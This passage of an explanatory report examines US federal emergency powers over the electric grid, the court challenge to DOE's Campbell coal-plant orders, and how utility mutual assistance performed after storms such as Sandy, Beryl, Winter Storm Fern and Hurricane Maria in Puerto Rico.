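Section 202(c) dates from 1935 and applies to public power utilities and cooperatives as well as investor-owned companies. Under the text on GovInfo, officials can issue an order without notice or a hearing. If the companies can't agree on payment, regulators can settle it after the order takes effect, so a payment dispute need not delay the electricity. A company that breaks an environmental rule because it had to follow the order is not liable, even if a court later overturns the order.

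In ordinary times, FERC has a weaker power under section 202(b). It can make a utility connect to another company or sell electricity to it, but only after a state commission or a power company requests the order and there has been an opportunity for a hearing. It can't force a sale that would leave the seller unable to serve its own customers properly, a limit that section 202(c) doesn't include.

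### Attacks and magnetic storms

Congress added section 215A in 2015. It covers cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that disable electronics) and geomagnetic storms (disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by solar activity), but not hurricanes.

The President must first identify the emergency in writing. The energy secretary can then order whatever measures he judges necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the high-voltage grid, or the power supply to important defence sites. The U.S. Code requires him to consult the ESCC first if there is time, which gives the council a formal role. The President must issue a new directive for each 15-day renewal.

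DOE appears never to have issued a 215A order. A President who identified such an emergency would have to notify Congress promptly, so the whole episode would be hard to keep secret. In 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the high-voltage grid, according to Breached.company. That declaration concerned foreign-made equipment, and there is no sign that it was the directive section 215A requires.

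The government was also slow to prepare to use the power. Congress gave DOE 180 days to write procedures for issuing orders quickly, but the final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2018) about 19 months after that deadline.

### Priority contracts and federal work orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a company to fill contracts that serve national defence before its other work. The Act's definition of national defence includes disaster response and the protection of critical infrastructure.

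Suppose a factory has promised its next ten transformers to a property developer, and a utility with a wrecked substation needs two of the same type. A priority rating would put the utility's order first, at the normal price, and the developer would wait. The rating would not increase the supply of transformers, although other parts of the Act let the government help pay for new factories.

In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the Defense Production Act to keep natural gas flowing to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose suppliers feared it couldn't pay. The Act's main powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

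If a state asks for emergency power at a hospital after a declared disaster, FEMA can give the job to the Army Corps of Engineers through a mission assignment. The Corps can use its own staff or hire contractors, as it did on a much larger scale in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. FEMA can't give a mission assignment to a private utility, which takes part only if it accepts a contract.

### Could an official send the crews?

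Section 202(c) covers electricity and the equipment that makes and carries it, and its text does not mention workers. The closest DOE has come to ordering line work is in Puerto Rico, where since May 2025 it has required the utility to clear vegetation around certain transmission lines. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) found no other vegetation order since 2000. The Puerto Rico order concerns the utility's own lines and does not require anyone else to lend it workers.

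Section 215A is a stronger basis for such an order, because "emergency measures" could arguably include sending crews or a spare transformer to another utility. But it applies only to emergencies caused by an attack or a geomagnetic storm, and it generally doesn't cover local distribution lines, where most storm damage occurs.

The Defense Production Act can apply after a hurricane and covers services as well as goods, so officials could probably make a line construction firm serve a storm-hit utility before its other customers. It would be harder to use the Act on another utility's employees. Priority ratings can't apply to employment contracts, and DOE's rules generally let a company turn down an order for a service it doesn't supply. A utility that repairs only its own lines could argue that it doesn't sell repairs. The Act also lets the President allocate services more directly, but using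 that power to move utility crews would be new and could be contested.

After an ordinary hurricane, an official who wants more lineworkers in Louisiana must either persuade other utilities to send them or help pay for contractors.

### Orders that grid operators asked for

DOE used section 202(c) in 16 events from 2000 to 2024, and in 23 more from the start of 2025 to 1 October 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service list. Many of the recent orders followed the older pattern, in which a grid operator or utility expects a shortage and asks for help.

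On 24 January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern brought extreme cold, the Texas grid operator ERCOT applied for an order and got it the same day. The order allowed ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centres and other large customers, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). ERCOT could use the generators only as a last resort, when it had begun cutting off customers or was about to. The order expired on 27 January.

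PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., also applied on the 24th. It expected record demand for electricity, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-2* (2026). In all, DOE issued 20 orders for the storm, including five extensions. These orders dealt with electricity supply, not repair crews.

A requested order often works more like permission than compulsion. Many power plants have pollution limits, and a grid operator may want a plant to exceed them for a few hours to avoid a blackout. In September 2023, for example, DOE let one coal unit and 16 gas units in Texas exceed their limits for four hours on each of two days. This gave the plants' owners legal protection and the grid operator more electricity.

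It is unclear how much difference the backup generator orders made. Seven grid operators asked for them during Fern and the cold weather that followed, but the Congressional Research Service could not determine how much anyone used the generators. An unused order can still be worth having as insurance, especially if it costs little and expires within days.

### Keeping a coal plant open

DOE has also ordered seven plants to stay available after their owners had planned to retire them, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The grid operators do not appear to have asked for these orders.

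On 23 May 2025, DOE ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, and MISO, the regional grid operator, to keep the utility's J.H. Campbell coal plant available for 90 days. Consumers Energy had planned to close the plant on 31 May and had arranged replacement power. The state commission and MISO had approved the closure. DOE has kept renewing the requirement, and the seventh order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027.

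DOE argues that demand is growing while the country loses plants that can run in any weather. In a July 2025 study, it projected that data centres would add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030 and other users would add 51. It estimated that if supply grew slowly, the country would be short of power for 817 hours a year, compared with 8.1 hours under current conditions. DOE did not present these hours as a forecast of blackouts, and acknowledged that grid operators would not allow demand to grow so far beyond supply.

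Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that keeping plants such as Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* reported. The best operating evidence comes from Eddystone, a Pennsylvania plant under a similar order. Its two units ran for a combined 124 hours from 26 to 29 January, about two-thirds of the time they could have run, according to Modern Power Systems. These hours show that the units were useful during the storm, but not that customers would have lost power without them. PJM, the grid operator there, had publicly supported the original order.

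Critics reply that regulators had already checked whether the grid could manage without Campbell. Klass and Owen (2026) object in *The President and the Power Grid* that the President is using a law meant for war and sudden emergencies, and taking over decisions that Congress gave to FERC. Environmental groups add that there is no evidence that Campbell has ever prevented an outage.

Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping the plant open through 30 June 2026 at $259 million, after subtracting $239 million in revenue from the regional market, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. Revenue therefore covered just under half of the implied total cost of $498 million. The net cost averaged about $650,000 a day from the planned closure to the end of June, consistent with the environmental groups' estimate of more than $600,000. The Sierra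 Club estimates that all the orders extending the lives of fossil fuel plants have cost more than $600 million, over half of it from Campbell.

DOE can order a plant to run immediately, but the owner may wait a long time to recover its costs because regulators have not settled who will pay. Consumers Energy wants to recover its costs from customers, and the case is still before FERC. On 1 October 2026, FERC rejected a cost recovery plan for the Centralia coal plant in Washington state, according to the law firm Benesch's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026).

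### What the court decided

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed with them on 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

DOE had argued that the law defines emergencies broadly and lets the secretary judge whether one exists. The judges held that he must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must need immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". States decide which power plants utilities build and close, so DOE can step in only when states, utilities and grid operators can't or won't act in time.

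The Campbell order failed that test. DOE had relied partly on a NERC assessment that found adequate resources for normal peak demand in the region, and DOE had acknowledged that MISO had bought enough capacity for the summer. DOE later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, but this argument was even weaker because states and grid operators have time to plan for such risks.

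Under the ruling, DOE can act before a disaster begins. The judges gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that might cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. DOE could intervene if it had reason to believe the state would not.

DOE has asked the full court to rehear the case. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the request (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Michigan and the environmental groups opposed it on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the case could still go to the Supreme Court. Challenges to other plant orders have been waiting for the outcome.

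The November order is less clearly an act of defiance than CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* suggests. The judges set aside only the first order, which had already expired, and a rehearing request normally delays a ruling's formal effect. But the November order depends on a view of emergencies that the judges rejected, so it is unlikely to survive if their ruling stands.

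Congress could also change the law. One Senate bill would allow DOE to delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. A House bill would limit section 202(c) to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months.

### How reliability rules became binding

The government has more settled authority over preventing blackouts on the high-voltage grid. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a 1965 blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. NERC wrote rules for operating the grid but relied on persuasion and peer pressure to get companies to follow them.

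On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. A faulty alarm system kept its operators from seeing how serious the problem was. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had broken NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory and penalize companies that broke them.

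Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC chose NERC as the official standards body in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with possible fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC still wrote the standards, drawing on the industry's expertise, but a regulator could now punish companies for ignoring them.

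Congress did not create a similar duty to lend crews, probably because a utility that refuses to send them makes someone else's outage last longer but does not usually cause a new one. An untrimmed tree in Ohio, by contrast, can black out New York, and New Yorkers can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful neighbouring utility.

Tree trimming is also easier to check than crew lending. An inspector can measure the gap between a branch and a line, but it is hard to judge whether a utility had good reason to refuse to lend crews. Voluntary rules clearly failed in 2003, whereas utilities have sent thousands of workers after major storms without being legally required to.

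Under section 215, NERC can enforce standards only for the high-voltage grid, and it can't set standards for whether a utility has enough facilities or provides adequate service. Most borrowed crews repair local lines, which states oversee. A federal rule requiring utilities to lend crews, or to employ a minimum number of lineworkers for local repairs, would probably need a new law.

### What compulsion can and cannot do

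The best argument for letting the government compel firms to help is that some have no reason to do so otherwise. The threat of exclusion from the mutual assistance network won't persuade a utility that never expects to need other utilities' crews, but a government order could. Officials can also act before companies finish negotiating, and they can waive air pollution limits, which utilities can't change by agreement.

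But officials need good information to use such a power well. Suppose a hurricane has hit the coast and may turn inland, where a utility has 300 lineworkers who could travel. The utility knows its network and how many workers it would need if the storm came. An official would have to rely largely on the utility's report, and a utility that feared losing its crews would have a reason to understate how many it could spare. The 2026 storm orders largely avoided this problem because the grid operators knew what they needed and asked for it.

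An order also cannot create skilled labour. Sending 300 lineworkers to the coast leaves 300 fewer inland. The order would bind their employer more easily than the workers themselves, some of whom might quit or refuse to travel. If officials always took crews from the best-staffed utilities, those utilities would have less reason to employ extra people. The court raised a similar concern about power plants, warning that ordering old plants to stay open distorts the prices that encourage companies to build new ones.

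Liability would also need to be settled. Sections 202(c) and 215A both protect against liability for violations of environmental law, and 215A also covers violations of the Federal Power Act and NERC's standards. Neither section generally stops a homeowner from suing over damage that a visiting crew causes. The Defense Production Act gives broader protection to companies that follow its orders, but it doesn't provide the rules on supervision, safety and rest that make borrowed crews useful.

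Congress could create a narrower power to order utilities to send crews, modelled on section 202(b). A utility could ask for an order only after the voluntary networks had failed to find enough people, and the responding utility could refuse if sending crews would endanger service to its own customers. Utilities already give that as their main reason for declining requests, so the power would help only if some of them were holding back crews they could safely spare.

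## How well has mutual assistance worked after mainland storms?

Mutual assistance has usually gathered tens of thousands of workers from across the country within days of a large storm. It has been less reliable at getting them to the worst-hit places early and putting them to work immediately. It is hard to say how much sooner power returned because of them, since the figures utilities publish after a storm don't measure this.

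### What the usual figures measure

Utilities and officials generally report how many customers lost power, how many workers came and how long repairs took. A customer is one electricity meter, which can serve a small flat or a care home with hundreds of residents. Analysts often measure repair time as the time until 95% of affected customers have power again. The last few customers can wait many more days, and some homes need an electrician before they can safely receive electricity.

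PA Consulting's *Hurricane Beryl After-Action Final Report* (2024), which the Houston utility CenterPoint commissioned, compares Beryl with four earlier storms in the city, including a derecho (a fast-moving line of violent thunderstorms).

| Storm in Houston | Peak customers out | Workers (approx.) | Days to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas, 2021 | 502,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Derecho, May 2024 | 858,000 | 6,700 | 7 |
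| Harvey, 2017 | 1.27 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| Ike, 2008 | 2.1 million | 12,000 | 18 |
| Beryl, July 2024 | 2.1 million | 15,000 | 11 |

Except after Beryl, repairs took longer when more workers came, because utilities request more help when the damage is worse. A simple comparison therefore makes outside help look harmful. Ike and Beryl are the most comparable storms because they cut off power to about the same number of customers. CenterPoint had 25% more workers for Beryl and finished a week sooner, but it replaced 8,500 poles after Ike and 3,025 after Beryl, which could explain the whole difference in repair time.

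After Beryl, CenterPoint had 583 line workers of its own and 666 contractors who already worked on its system, and another 10,354 workers came from elsewhere. If the combined workforce averaged half its full size over the 11 days, the job took about 64,000 worker-days. By this rough estimate, the 1,249 local workers would have needed about 51 days to do it alone.

That estimate assumes no outside help at all. Without the voluntary network, CenterPoint would still have hired contractors, so the network's own contribution was smaller. How much smaller is unknown, because PA Consulting's count of mutual assistance workers doesn't separate contractors from crews lent by other utilities.

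The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of utilities. Entergy Texas finished its Beryl repairs in 8 days, Texas-New Mexico Power (TNMP) in 9 and CenterPoint in 11. Yet PA Consulting gives CenterPoint the shortest average restoration time, at 43 hours, compared with 55 for TNMP and 72 for Entergy.

CenterPoint's average is hard to believe. Venegoni (2024), in *Investigation of Emergency Preparedness and Response by Utilities in Houston*, reported for the staff of the Texas utility commission that 1.7 million customers across the state were still without power two days after landfall, down from 2.7 million, of whom CenterPoint served 2.2 million. Even if no other utility had restored anyone's power by then, at least 1.2 million of CenterPoint's customers had been out for 48 hours. PA Consulting may have averaged over separate outages instead of customers.

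Official reliability statistics don't help much either. When Texas judges a utility's service, it leaves out severe weather that cuts power to at least 10% of customers, which excludes the storms in which utilities borrow the most crews. Staff at the state utility commission want a separate standard for such storms, with penalties above the current cap of $25,000 per violation. The National Academies' *Restoring Grid Function After a Major Disruption* recommends that DOE and utilities study past outages together, because the many reports on single storms rarely produce shared lessons.

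### Sandy and the shortage of crews

Superstorm Sandy struck the north-eastern United States at the end of October 2012. The U.S. Department of Energy (2013) reported that outages peaked at over 8.5 million customers across all the affected states. Some accounts give figures as high as 10 million, perhaps because they include everyone who lost power at any point.

Three days after Sandy, nearly 4.5 million customers in 12 states still had no power, according to DiSavino and Houlihan in *Nearly 4.5 Million Still Without Power in Northeast Due Sandy*. Utilities had restored power to just under half of the customers who lost it. Some customers in New York and New Jersey waited weeks. On 7 November, a second storm brought snow and coastal flooding and cut off power to more than 150,000 customers.

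Hurricane Irene cut power to about 8.4 million people a year before Sandy, almost as many as Sandy did. Yet the U.S. Department of Energy's *Comparing the Impacts of Northeast Hurricanes on Energy Infrastructure* (2013) concludes that Sandy did greater and longer-lasting damage to the region's energy systems and required more government help. The number of customers who lose power is evidently a poor guide to the amount of repair work.

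EEI counted 67,000 mutual assistance workers from 80 utilities after Hurricane Sandy. About 14,000 went to Long Island, according to ENR's *Post-Sandy Repair Crews Push On After Ten Days*, and more than 4,000 went to the New Jersey utility PSE&G. T&D World reported that PSE&G said it could not have managed its recovery without them. That is plausible, but the company said it while thanking its helpers and had not tried to measure their effect.

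Many of these workers came later than utilities wanted. Con Edison, which serves New York City, asked for crews before Sandy arrived, but American Electric Power (AEP) and several other companies couldn't send any, according to Claims Journal's *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm* (2013). The storm was wide enough to threaten the companies lending crews as well as those borrowing them. AEP serves more than 5.3 million customers in 11 states, and Sandy brought blizzard conditions to the Appalachians, where part of AEP's network lies.

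New York's Moreland Commission, a state panel that investigated the response, also found that the mutual aid programme allocated utility employees but not contractors, so companies could still compete for contractors. The panel wanted utilities to agree before a storm on how to share both.

David Owens, then an EEI vice president, told Claims Journal that he didn't think the programme had failed, because nobody had foreseen such damage. The storm's size explains why there were too few crews. But the regions also lacked an agreed way to divide the crews they had, which the industry could have fixed earlier. It fixed this in 2013 by merging some regional groups and creating the National Response Event framework.

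Government helped mostly with transport, fuel and information. The Air Force flew bucket trucks from California to New York, which the utilities could hardly have arranged themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy published situation reports twice a day and worked on fuel shortages, according to its *Energy Emergency Preparedness Quarterly* (2013).

In a survey the January after Hurricane Sandy, customers scored utilities 610 out of 1,000 for their response, state governments 611 and the federal government 539, according to Electricity Forum's *Utilities responsiveness more effective than federal government during Sandy*. The scores reflect customers' views of preparation, recovery work and communication, and few customers would have seen federal work such as airlifts or fuel deliveries to depots.

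### One hurricane after another

The next large test came in 2017, when Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in late August and Irma reached Florida about two weeks later. The Edison Electric Institute's *From Superstorm Sandy to Today* counts more than 10,000 workers for Harvey and more than 60,000 for Irma. Irma's total includes the affected companies' own staff, so it isn't comparable with Sandy's 67,000 outside workers.

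EEI writes that the regional groups supported Texas and Louisiana while crews along the East Coast stayed in place for a second hurricane, Irma. EEI presents this as a success, and keeping those crews back was probably sensible. But it meant they couldn't help in Texas, where Houston's repairs took ten days.

The industry never formally declared a National Response Event for either storm. EEI says the regions still used the framework as a basis for daily calls, and an AEP executive praised the new RAMP-UP software for letting the Southeast and Midwest groups hold a joint call. EEI, the industry's trade association, published both claims a month after Irma. They suggest that communication between regions had improved since Sandy, but they don't show that the national team could settle a serious dispute over crews.

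In 2024 two hurricanes again hit Florida and its neighbours in quick succession. Helene crossed Florida and Georgia in late September and caused disastrous floods in the mountains of western North Carolina. Milton hit Florida about two weeks later, so Florida utilities needed line crews again while crews were still rebuilding in the mountains.

### Beryl: a late start in Houston

Beryl was a much smaller storm and mostly affected one city. It came ashore in Texas early on 8 July 2024 as a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest class. The commission's staff found that Texas utilities received help from as far away as Missouri and Alabama but had trouble putting so many people to work.

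Until 4 July, forecasts had the storm heading towards Mexico. By early on 6 July they showed it landing at Matagorda Bay, south-west of Houston, and they hardly changed after that. AEP Texas, whose territory had been in the storm's projected path first, began asking for mutual assistance on 5 July. According to Venegoni, CenterPoint asked on 6 July and TNMP on the morning of landfall. PA Consulting instead says that CenterPoint approached the regional groups on 7 July and that TNMP made its first request on 6 July. The two reviews may be counting different kinds of request.

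CenterPoint also badly underestimated how many workers it would need. Its computer model used data from only one hurricane, Ike. Starting two days before landfall, the model produced estimates ranging from 538 workers for 14 days to 2,559 workers for 5 days, or about 12,800 worker-days at the higher end. CenterPoint actually used 14,000 workers over 11 days, not counting damage assessors. Even if only half of them worked on an average day, that is 77,000 worker-days, six times the higher estimate.

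By the night before landfall, the company had secured about 2,500 outside workers, a sixth of the final workforce. That number is close to the model's highest figure, but this may be a coincidence, since the commission's staff concluded that the model had little influence on decisions.

Crews need a staging site where they can check in, collect materials and get their assignments. Only 4 of CenterPoint's 22 sites were ready to dispatch crews on the day of landfall. By the evening of 10 July, 21 were open. PA Consulting praises this as a rapid deployment and judges the response generally consistent with industry standards. The commission's staff were more critical and recommended that CenterPoint train enough people to run 25 or 30 sites at once. Both views are reasonable, because opening 17 more sites in three days was fast, but a company on the Gulf Coast could have planned for more of them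 in advance.

Supervision was another bottleneck. One CenterPoint coordinator often guided ten visiting crews, or about 40 people, whereas PA Consulting's benchmark is seven to ten people per supervisor. Staff tracked the crews on a spreadsheet that they had to correct several times a day. Many of the work packages that damage assessors prepared were incomplete, so crews often inspected the lines again. Managers did not approve one day's plan until 7:22 that evening.

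These problems also weaken the estimate that local workers alone would have needed 51 days. A small local workforce would have known the network and needed less supervision, so it might have got more done per person. Adding another thousand visiting workers to the 15,000 would probably have achieved little without more people to direct them.

About a million customers in Texas still had no power four days after landfall. CenterPoint alone had about 207,000 customers without power on the afternoon of 15 July, according to Houston Landing's *CenterPoint reports 2 million customers restored*, and roughly 78,000 after eight days, according to PA Consulting. The company therefore took about eight days to restore power to 95% of the customers who had lost it.

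### Fern: many workers and a slow finish

Utilities moved earlier for Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. Over a million customers lost power, and by 26 January, two days after the storm began, companies had sent 63,000 workers from 43 states to the affected areas, according to 710 WOR's *Winter Storm Fern Leaves Over 1 Million Without Power* (2026). Many of the workers had been waiting nearby before the ice arrived. All three types of utility took part, according to T&D World's *Electric Power Industry Mobilizes; Restoration from Winter Storm Fern Continues*.

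After Winter Storm Fern, utilities had restored power to more than 370,000 customers by 27 January and about 685,000 by the following evening. Reaching 865,000 took about three more days, as T&D World's *Winter Storm Fern in Pictures* (2026) reported. Restoration typically slows like this because crews first make the repairs that reconnect the most people. On 1 February, about 90% of affected customers had power again, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *An Historic Restoration Effort* (2026). All these figures come from the institute.

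| Storm | Peak customers out | Workers | Customers per worker | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy | 8.5 million | 67,000 | 127 | 47% restored after 3 days |
| Beryl (CenterPoint only) | 2.1 million | 15,000 | 140 | 95% after about 8 days |
| Fern | Just over 1 million | 65,000 | About 15 | 90% after 8 days |

The response to Fern had about nine times as many workers per customer as the response to Beryl, but repairs went no faster. This is probably partly because ice does more damage per customer, especially along rural lines that serve few homes. The workers were also spread across a huge area, and some must have been waiting in places where the ice did little damage.

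The national number of workers in the field is a poor guide to how soon one city gets help. Energy Central's *Winter Storm Fern is wreaking havoc* reported nearly 900,000 outages on 25 January, over 300,000 of them in Tennessee, more than in any other state counted. By 27 January more than 65,000 workers were in the field nationally, but Nashville's city-owned utility had made its large requests late and didn't get its first main wave of workers until the 31st.

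The industry tries to avoid late requests by sending crews before the storm, as it did for Fern. Southern Company spent more than $7 million positioning people and supplies before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to the National Academies. Given CenterPoint's experience, that seems reasonable for a large company on the Gulf Coast. A small town would find it much harder to pay for crews it might not use.

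### Beds, fuel and blocked roads

Hotels near a disaster often lose power too. CenterPoint had learned this from earlier storms, so it also housed crews in camper units that slept eight people each, and it ran buses to the staging sites, which supplied food and fuel. It placed many of these sites well outside the city to keep them clear of the storm, but this made the crews' daily drives to work longer. PA Consulting suggests lending generators to hotels and choosing sites closer to the utility's service centres.

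Debris then blocked main roads, and some crews sat idle until someone cleared a way through. Residents who had been without power for days saw parked trucks and assumed nobody was working. A few people threatened crews with weapons, and CenterPoint moved one staging site for safety. Because phone networks were damaged, TNMP at times couldn't reach its visiting crews in remote areas. The commission's staff recommended backup communications for local and visiting crews, and storm drills that include neighbouring utilities and local government.

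Crews can be delayed while they are still hundreds of miles from the damage. After Sandy, out-of-state convoys lost time at weigh stations and toll roads, and each state had its own permit rules, according to NASEO's *Multi-State Fleet Response Workshop Report* (2013). The industry has since made clear progress. For Harvey and Irma, EEI worked with a multi-state group to get waivers from the affected states and the states that convoys crossed.

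How crews get past police roadblocks is less settled. The National Academies found that crews can't always reach damaged equipment quickly because they have no standing arrangements with law enforcement. EEI and others have sought informal agreements with senior officials, but the officer at the roadblock may not know about any such agreement. After an attack, police might also treat a wrecked substation as a crime scene.

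One proposal would give selected utility workers official first-responder status. Utilities want the access that comes with this status, but the proposal has stalled over liability and a fear that states could then take control of the crews or give them other work. The National Academies recommend formal credentials that settle those questions in advance.

### Contractors, and damage too great for repair

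After Sandy, the industry accepted part of the Moreland Commission's criticism, and EEI now includes contractors in its national pool. CenterPoint had agreements with contractors and aggregators (firms that assemble crews from many employers) before the storm season. It began talking to one aggregator six days before Beryl's landfall.

These steps reduce last-minute bidding but don't end it. The storm totals can't show how often a richer utility drew crews away from one with worse damage.

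Visiting line crews can replace poles and wire, but a flooded substation may need equipment that takes months to obtain, and a washed-out mountain road has to be rebuilt before trucks can use it. Mobile generators can supply a hospital or water plant in the meantime. After Beryl, CenterPoint borrowed 12 generators from two other Texas utilities. But it had no list of suitable sites, and it never found a place for three of its units, including one it had borrowed, because their voltage or size didn't fit.

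The industry's main answer to this kind of damage is to prevent it. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2019), the Edison Electric Institute recommends stronger equipment, tree trimming, burying some lines and sharing spares, with measures chosen to suit each region rather than to meet a national standard. Houston offers some evidence that stronger equipment works. Ike knocked out 31% of CenterPoint's transmission lines and 18% of its substations, while Beryl knocked out 8% and 2%. PA Consulting credits the investments CenterPoint made between the storms, though differences in the storms' strength and path may explain part of the improvement.

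CenterPoint's local lines did much worse. Beryl shut down 1,202 circuits, almost all of them among the company's 1,675 overhead circuits. Many had too few switches to isolate a fault, so one fallen tree could black out a large area. More switches would have reduced the number of customers who lost power, regardless of how many crews came later.

EEI's members have a financial interest in this advice, because investor-owned utilities normally earn a return on what they build, and EEI stresses that they should recover their costs promptly. The advice may still be right, but regulators have to check which projects would shorten outages. To do that, they need detailed records of damage and repair, which the industry has been slow to compile.

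## What happened in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria?

Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and restoring it to every customer who could safely receive it took until August 2018. The island's utility did not ask the mainland industry for crews until six weeks after the storm, and those crews took about three more months to arrive in large numbers. The Army Corps of Engineers supplied the most lineworkers but started slowly, because it had never led a large power restoration after a domestic disaster.

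### A bankrupt utility on an island

The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), owned by the island's government, had about 1.5 million customers and $9 billion of debt. A federal oversight board had put it into a process similar to bankruptcy in July 2017. According to GAO's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a review by Congress's audit office, PREPA had neglected its grid for years and cancelled its tree-trimming programme for lack of money. FEMA officials told the auditors that the untrimmed trees helped destroy power lines.

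Hurricane Irma passed close to Puerto Rico two weeks before Maria and left 66% of customers without power according to GAO, or 70% according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico*. Maria then affected 80% of the transmission lines, distribution lines and substations, according to initial estimates reported by DVIDS, the US military's media service.

Trucks could not drive to Puerto Rico from Florida. A barge from the mainland took six or seven days, plus time for loading and unloading, according to FEMA (2018). The port of San Juan reopened after three days, but only in daylight, and every port and airport had limited capacity for about a week. Maria also knocked out 95% of mobile phone towers. PREPA had few spare materials on the island, and some of its equipment was not standard on the mainland. Utilities in Texas and Florida were buying supplies at the same time to repair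 damage from Harvey and Irma.

FEMA's plans for a disaster in Puerto Rico did not account for the badly maintained grid or the government's shortage of cash. Both problems were public knowledge, and the agency later acknowledged that it could have made better use of such information.

### From landfall to the last customer

Most of the dates below come from GAO's timeline. PREPA could not estimate the share of customers with power until January 2018.

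| Date | Days after landfall | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2017 | 0 | Maria cuts off power to the whole island |
| 21–22 September | 1–2 | The governor asks New York's governor for help, and New York sends 10 people to assess the grid |
| 26 September | 6 | PREPA awards a repair contract to Whitefish Energy |
| 30 September | 10 | FEMA assigns grid repair to the Army Corps |
| 15–18 October | 25–28 | The Corps awards its first two repair contracts |
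| 19 October | 29 | PREPA awards a contract to a second company, Cobra |
| 31 October | 41 | PREPA asks the mainland industry for mutual aid |
| 22 November | 63 | The governor appoints a Power Restoration Coordinator |
| 3 January 2018 | 105 | 58% of customers have power |
| 2 February | 135 | Mutual aid lineworkers first appear in the weekly count |
| 3 April | 195 | 96% of customers have power |
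| 18 May | 240 | The Corps' grid repair mission ends |
| 15 August | 329 | All customers who can safely receive power have it |

The final figure leaves out buildings too damaged to reconnect. Some customers depended on temporary generators, which still supplied the small islands of Vieques and Culebra that December.

### Why PREPA hired Whitefish

Whitefish was a Montana contractor with two employees on the day of the storm, according to SEJ's *Puerto Rico Moves To Cancel Grid Repair Contract With Whitefish Energy* (2017). PREPA first dealt with Whitefish between the two hurricanes, when it was one of two mainland companies to answer a request for transmission repairs.

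Utility Dive reported that PREPA's chief executive, Ricardo Ramos, said he did not call other utilities because he was unsure PREPA could repay them and had lost communications the day after Maria. Otherwise, he said, he would have both called for mutual aid and hired Whitefish.

Lost communications can explain the first week or so of the delay. APPA needed more than a week to reach PREPA, and by the time APPA held its first call, PREPA had hired Whitefish. But PREPA told the industry and government officials on that call that it did not need mutual aid, and it did not ask for any until about a month later.

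The worry about money is a more convincing explanation. On 26 September the federal government raised its share of emergency costs to 100%, but FEMA normally reimburses utilities only after they pay, and PREPA had little cash. Ramos said he accepted the Corps' offer immediately because it was "financially a better model". But Whitefish also expected payment, so doubts about money do not fully explain why PREPA chose it instead of help from other utilities. Michael Hyland, who coordinated APPA's response, told Utility Dive that hiring contractors after a disaster was not unusual.

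Whitefish soon had about 200 line workers in place. It said it had completed work on two major transmission lines across the mountains, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Puerto Rico moves to cancel Whitefish power contract after uproar* (2017). Fortune's *Puerto Rico and Whitefish Defend $300 Million Power Grid Restoration Contract* (2017) reported that a month after the storm, more than 80% of the island still lacked power, and PREPA and Whitefish were defending their $300 million deal against critics in Congress.

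Criticism grew when a copy of the contract appeared online, showing a clause that blocked oversight of costs and profits. FEMA denied any part in choosing the company and, in its press statement *Updated* (2017), called the contract's claim of FEMA approval inaccurate. Two days later the governor moved to cancel the contract, which ended on 30 November. That week the number of lineworkers under PREPA's contractors fell from 956 to 467, presumably because Whitefish's crews left.

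The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, DHS OIG (2020), later found that PREPA had followed federal rules in hiring Whitefish without competition, but that the costs may not have been reasonable. The inspector general also faulted PREPA's oversight of the Cobra contract.

### The Corps had no repair contract ready

Federal officials decided early that the usual help from neighbouring states would not be enough. FEMA gave the Corps a mission assignment to lead the repairs, partly because PREPA was overwhelmed and short of cash. The Corps could hire crews with federal money, so nobody had to rely on PREPA's credit.

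But the Corps had no contract in place for repairing a grid. It brought in its first lineworkers through an existing public works contract. A competing company then formally challenged one of the Corps's contracts, which delayed the arrival of more workers. FEMA officials told GAO that the Corps also took longer to buy supplies than a utility would, because it had to follow federal purchasing rules.

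The Corps and its contractors had 491 lineworkers on the island on 3 November, almost five weeks after the Corps received its assignment. Three months later they had 3,077, just over half of the 5,956 lineworkers there.

The Corps was much better prepared to supply temporary power. By the end of May 2018, it had installed more than 2,300 generators at hospitals, water plants and other critical sites. The previous record was 310, after Hurricane Katrina. But FEMA and the Corps couldn't meet every request because they ran short of small generators and some machines failed after long use.

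### Utility crews under a unified command

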